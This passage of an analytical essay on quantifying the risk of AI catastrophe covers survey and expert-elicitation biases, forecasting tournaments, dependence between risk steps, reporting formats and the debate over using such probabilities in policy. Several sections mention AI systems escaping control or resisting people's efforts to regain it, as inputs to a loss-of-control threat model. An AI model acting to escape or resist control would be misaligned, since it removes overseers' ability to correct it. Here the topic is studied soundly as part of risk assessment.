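The formula also shows that the effect of a measure matters as much as the risk. If testing removed only a thousandth of the risk, its break-even probability would rise from 0.05% to 5%. Most of the surveys ask only how likely a catastrophe is, so an assessor also needs to estimate the measure's effect with the same care, rather than guess it.

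### Rival models

In the panel's written comments, some forecasters expected smaller disasters to prompt governments to act before AI could kill a tenth of humanity, and others were less confident of this. An assessor can represent this structural disagreement with two models.

Suppose AI has a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe each year. Over 25 years, the total risk is 22%. Now suppose there is also a 5% chance each year of a smaller disaster, after which governments impose controls that end the risk. The total falls to 13%. Both models use the same 1%, so varying that input would not show the effect of leaving out the possibility of a smaller disaster.

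Engineers who assess a nuclear plant can often work from the failure rates of its parts. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) explains that this is difficult for AI because modern systems don't divide neatly into components with known failure rates, and they may fail in ways nobody anticipated. The paper compares the task to modelling a control system that could rewrite its own logic while running. It recommends searching for hazards systematically, starting from what a system can do, what it knows and what it has access to. The resulting list will still be incomplete, and the assessor has to state this in the report.

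### Inputs with data and inputs without

Some inputs to an AI catastrophe model do have data. Researchers test AI systems on tasks of known difficulty, and the FBI records losses from cybercrime, which were nearly $21 billion in 2025. For these inputs, the assessor can follow EPA's ordinary rules on sampling and surrogate data.

Other inputs, such as the chance that people could regain control after a serious failure, rest on judgment alone. People often disagree most about these inputs, as Carlsmith and the superforecasters did, so better data on AI abilities would do little to bring their overall estimates closer together.

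### Eliciting the judgments

An AI catastrophe assessment could use much of the protocol from the study of fine particles, including choosing the experts by a written rule and publishing each expert's answers and reasons.

A mass survey omits most of this. AI Impacts sent 19,874 invitations and got a response rate of about 10%. About half of those who answered a question about extinction or disempowerment put the probability at 10% or more, so only about 4% of those invited are known to hold that view. The computer scientist Thomas Dietterich told Scientific American, in *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, that he declined to take part in an earlier round because he thought many of the questions took an "AI-doomer" perspective. If many people stayed away for that reason, the results are too high. AI Impacts also thinks its sample probably contains too few researchers from the leading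 AI companies, who publish less than they used to, and this could bias the results in either direction.

Who answers a survey can greatly affect the result. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), people attending a talk at Harvard answered nearly the same question as the researchers in the 2023 survey. Their median answer was between 40% and 60%, compared with 5% for the researchers.

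Wording can also change the answers experts give. When AI Impacts asked when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people, the date for a 50% chance was 2042. When it asked instead about automating every occupation, the date was 2098. An interviewer could show an expert both answers and ask which one to keep, which usually isn't possible with a questionnaire.

The Delphi study would have benefited from the same kind of check. If 18 independent risks each have more than a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030, the chance of at least one is over 85%. But the Forecasting Research Institute's experts put the chance of an AI-driven catastrophe by 2031 at no more than 25%, using the same $100 billion threshold and a much lower threshold for deaths. The two results may be compatible, since the Delphi risks overlap and include gradual harms such as inequality.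 Still, some of the Delphi experts might have revised their answers if they had seen the 85% figure.

An AI panel would lack comparable evidence and would have mainly arguments to work from. It is also unclear who would meet EPA's definition of an expert. AI researchers know how the systems work but not necessarily how governments and armies would respond to losing control of an AI system. Superforecasters have good records, but on other subjects. One solution is to have AI researchers judge the technical steps and specialists in security or emergency planning judge whether people could contain a failure.

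The assessor should ask each expert for a range as well as a best estimate. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that about half the variation in the panel's forecasts came from disagreement between experts and the other half from each expert's own uncertainty. Publishing only the best estimates would leave out that uncertainty.

### Short-range forecasts as test questions

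Cooke's method weights experts by their answers to test questions, and no AI catastrophe has happened that could supply those questions. The nearest available test is how well people predict AI progress over a few years.

The largest trial so far began in 2022, when 169 superforecasters and subject specialists made forecasts in a tournament on existential risk. By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that the two groups did about equally well overall. But Narayanan and Kapoor report that the median estimate of the risk of human extinction from AI by 2100 was 0.38% among the superforecasters and 3% among the AI experts. Weighting the groups by their accuracy would therefore do little to narrow this eightfold gap.

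Short-range tests are more useful for judging forecasts of AI abilities. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), panelists predicted the length of the longest software task that an AI system would complete 80% of the time by the end of 2026, measured by how long the task takes a human expert. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened in April, and the experts' median forecast was 3.4 hours. On 8 May, before the survey closed, the testing organization METR added a model that reached 3.1 hours. This suggests that the panel underestimated the pace of progress, but it is only one question, and it does not test whether people could contain a system that escaped control.

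Longer-range forecasts of AI abilities also have a mixed record. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes, from limited data, a tendency to place human-level AI 15 to 25 years away regardless of when the forecast is made. The AI Impacts surveys don't fit that pattern, because their median date went from 45 years away in 2016 to 18 in 2024. Forecasts that change this much are a poor basis for scoring anyone.

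The most serious problem is that accuracy on ordinary questions is very weak evidence of accuracy on rare events. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters. The first always gives the true probability, and the second does the same except that she never goes below 1%, even for a one-in-a-million event. Under a common scoring rule, it would take about a hundred million forecasts to be 95% sure of seeing the first do better. Their calculation assumes that the two forecasters answer different questions. If they answered the same ones, luck would affect both alike, and roughly 100,000 questions would be enough. That is still far more than the 38 the tournament had produced in three years.

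An assessor could make the test more relevant by scoring experts on their forecasts of actual harm. The institute's panel has forecast how much cybercrime loss the FBI will report for 2026, with medians of $25 billion if AI progress is slow and $31 billion if it is rapid. But both forecasts depend on how AI develops up to 2030, so nobody will know for years which one to score. Weighting experts by short-range accuracy seems reasonable for questions about AI abilities and recurring losses, but equal weights are easier to defend for the steps that would turn a serious accident into a catastrophe.

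### A dependence test with three steps

Suppose a catastrophe requires three steps, and the assessor thinks each one has a probability of either 0.2 or 0.8, with both values equally likely. If the three probabilities vary independently, the mean chance of all three steps is:

0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 12.5%

Now suppose they move together, so that all three are low or all three are high:

(0.2³ + 0.8³) / 2 = (0.008 + 0.512) / 2 = 26%

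The estimates for the individual steps are the same in both cases, but the risk more than doubles. With six steps instead of three, the risk would rise more than eightfold, from 1.6% to 13%.

There are good reasons to expect some dependence of this kind. If AI systems turn out to be hard to control, developers are more likely to build unsafe ones, those systems are more likely to cause serious damage, and people will find it harder to stop them.

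| Chance of all three steps | Probabilities independent | Probabilities move together |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 12.5% | 26% |
| 80th percentile | 12.8% | 51.2% |
| 95th percentile | 51.2% | 51.2% |

The 95th percentile doesn't change, because in both cases the worst combination has more than a 5% chance of being true. At the lake, dependence mainly affected the upper tail and didn't change the median. Here, an assessor who looked only at the 95th percentile would miss the effect of dependence.

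Defining each step as conditional on the earlier ones helps only if the experts apply the condition when they estimate. An expert who believes the three probabilities rise and fall together should give the first step 50%. If the first step happens, the high values become more likely, so the expert should give the second step 68% and the third 76%. Multiplying the three gives the correct 26%. An expert who says 50% three times has either assumed independence or forgotten the condition. The interviewer can check for this by asking, "Suppose the first step has happened. What do you now think about how hard these systems are to control?"

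If the experts can't describe how the three probabilities are related, the assessor can calculate the lowest and highest possible means. The mean is lowest, at 8%, when the probabilities are never all high or all low together, and it can be at most 26%. This range assumes that the steps are independent given their probabilities. Without that assumption, the Fréchet bounds for three steps with a 50% chance each range from zero to 50%.

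### Reporting numbers, bands, bounds or scenarios

The report would contain the exact questions, each expert's range and reasons, each model's result, and a calculation from single values. Reviewers also need a list of the pathways the assessor left out.

Wisakanto and colleagues think precise probabilities are the wrong format for unprecedented risks. They adapt probabilistic risk assessment from industries such as nuclear power and aerospace so that assessors place likelihood and severity in broad bands, such as orders of magnitude. Assessors record their evidence and assumptions in a workbook, which combines the results in a report card. In the example of the two measures, a band from 1% to 10% would justify testing, but it would not show whether the delay is justified, because the delay's break-even point of 4% falls inside the band.

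Bands work less well for the separate steps of an argument. If three steps each have a probability between 10% and 100%, their combined probability is between 0.1% and 100%. The assessor would do better to choose one band for the whole scenario or use narrower ranges for the steps. Combining many risks in one report card also requires an assumption about how much they overlap, as the Delphi results show.

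An assessor who can't defend a band may still be able to defend an upper limit. If there are good grounds for putting the last step at no more than 3%, the Fréchet bounds limit the total to 3%, and the delay is not worthwhile on the figures above. A useful lower limit is harder to establish, because it requires a lower limit for every step and some knowledge of how the steps are related.

The last option is to describe scenarios without giving them probabilities, which EPA also allows. The Forecasting Research Institute partly does this by estimating the risk separately for slow and rapid AI progress. A government can then plan for both and watch which one is happening.

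### A decision rule for a single event

A global catastrophe has no counterpart to the percentile of exposed people used to decide on a Superfund cleanup. The government could instead base its decision on the mean probability, an upper percentile of uncertainty, or the separate results for each expert and model.

The mean fits the break-even formula because the expected harm is the mean probability multiplied by the damage. Its weakness is that it depends on how the assessor combines the experts' estimates. If the concerned and skeptical groups get equal weight, the ordinary average of 20% and 0.12% is about 10%, which makes the delay worthwhile. Some forecasters prefer to convert the probabilities to odds and take the geometric mean, which gives 1.7%, too low to justify the delay. People discussing Bates's essay on AI risk disagreed about which kind of average to use. The ordinary average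 is right if the assessor thinks one of the groups is correct and gives each an even chance. The geometric mean makes more sense if both groups are making noisy estimates from the same evidence. The government has to decide which description fits before it sees the two results.

Showing the whole distribution, as Bates preferred, avoids the choice of average, but the government still has to choose a point on the distribution.

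An upper percentile is more cautious, which may appeal to people when the harm is irreversible. But very different situations can have the same upper percentile. If there is a 6% chance that the risk is 51%, and it is otherwise zero, the 95th percentile is the same as if the risk were certain to be 51%, although the mean is 3%. The percentile also depends on how the assessor asked the question. If an expert gives a single overall probability of 12.5%, there is no 95th percentile, but if the expert reaches 12.5% through the three uncertain steps, the 95th percentile is 51.2%.

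Reporting the two groups' results separately avoids both problems but doesn't always produce a decision. Both groups' estimates support testing, but only the concerned group's supports the delay. The government doesn't need to combine results that agree, and if they disagree, it can see which assumption is responsible before choosing weights. Separate results are therefore the best starting point, and the government can take the mean as a second step if a decision can't wait.

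### The dispute over filing any number

Narayanan and Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argue that governments should not base policy on probabilities of AI catastrophe. They consider three ways to justify a probability to a skeptic. Insurers use past frequencies, but no past events are similar enough to an AI catastrophe. Scientists can estimate the risk from large asteroids by combining physics with records of small impacts, but there is no comparable theory of technology and governance. The third way is to rely on the forecaster's judgment, but a track record can't show whether someone is good at judging such rare events.

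They also expect the estimates to be too high. People who worry about AI are more likely to study it or take up forecasting. The scoring rule in their example gives an infinite penalty for assigning zero to something that happens, but hardly any penalty for exaggerating a tiny risk.

Narayanan and Kapoor limit their argument to public policy. They don't object to companies using such forecasts, and they think forecasts of AI milestones can be useful to governments. But they believe a government that restricts people's freedom owes them a justification that doesn't depend on a controversial belief. They also worry about what even a small probability can justify. The break-even formula supports this worry, because the government in the example could spend up to $4 trillion to halve a 1% risk. They recommend policies that would help even if the risk were negligible, and they think restricting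 AI development would probably make the risk worse.

In a comment on the essay, Aryeh Englander replied that if nobody can estimate the risk, it is hard to be confident that restrictions would increase it. He agreed that policies should be worthwhile if the risk is low, but thought they should also be worthwhile if it is high. His reply seems right, and it weakens the essay's case against restrictions more than its case against numerical risk estimates.

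*A case for nuanced risk assessment*, by a product manager at the forecasting site Metaculus, defends probabilities as a complement to scenarios and a way to hold people accountable for their predictions about AI progress. Narayanan and Kapoor would accept much of this for forecasts of milestones, which can be checked fairly soon. *P(Doom) Estimates Shouldn't Inform Policy* (2024), from the podcast Doom Debates, accused them of misunderstanding Bayesian probability. But Narayanan and Kapoor accept that people can give probabilities for unique events, and object only that estimates for AI catastrophe have too little basis.

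A stronger reply is that a government still makes a judgment when it leaves out the number. If it rejects the delay, it is acting as though the risk is below 4%, or as though the delay would cost more or achieve less than the example assumes. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that the burden of proof falls on whoever wants to restrict people. That is a political principle, and someone who puts more weight on preventing irreversible harm could reasonably reject it.

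Both sides can find support in EPA's documents. Narayanan and Kapoor could cite EPA's policy requirement for "adequate supporting data". They could also cite the exclusion of human dose-response, a precedent for declining to accept a distribution for an important input while still regulating the chemical. Finally, they could point out that EPA says not every assessment warrants a quantitative treatment of uncertainty.

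Their critics could respond that the same document accepts probability as a degree of belief and says judgment can show the limits of what people know. EPA calls its principles a minimum that should not prevent new methods, and says Monte Carlo analysis may be useful when the consequences of a simplistic estimate are unacceptable. It also tells assessors that the insights from a quantitative analysis will generally be qualitative, such as which assumptions matter and which scientific disputes could change the conclusion. On that basis, an assessor could submit the three-step calculation as evidence that the experts need to discuss what the steps have in common, without asking anyone to believe either 12.5% or 26%.
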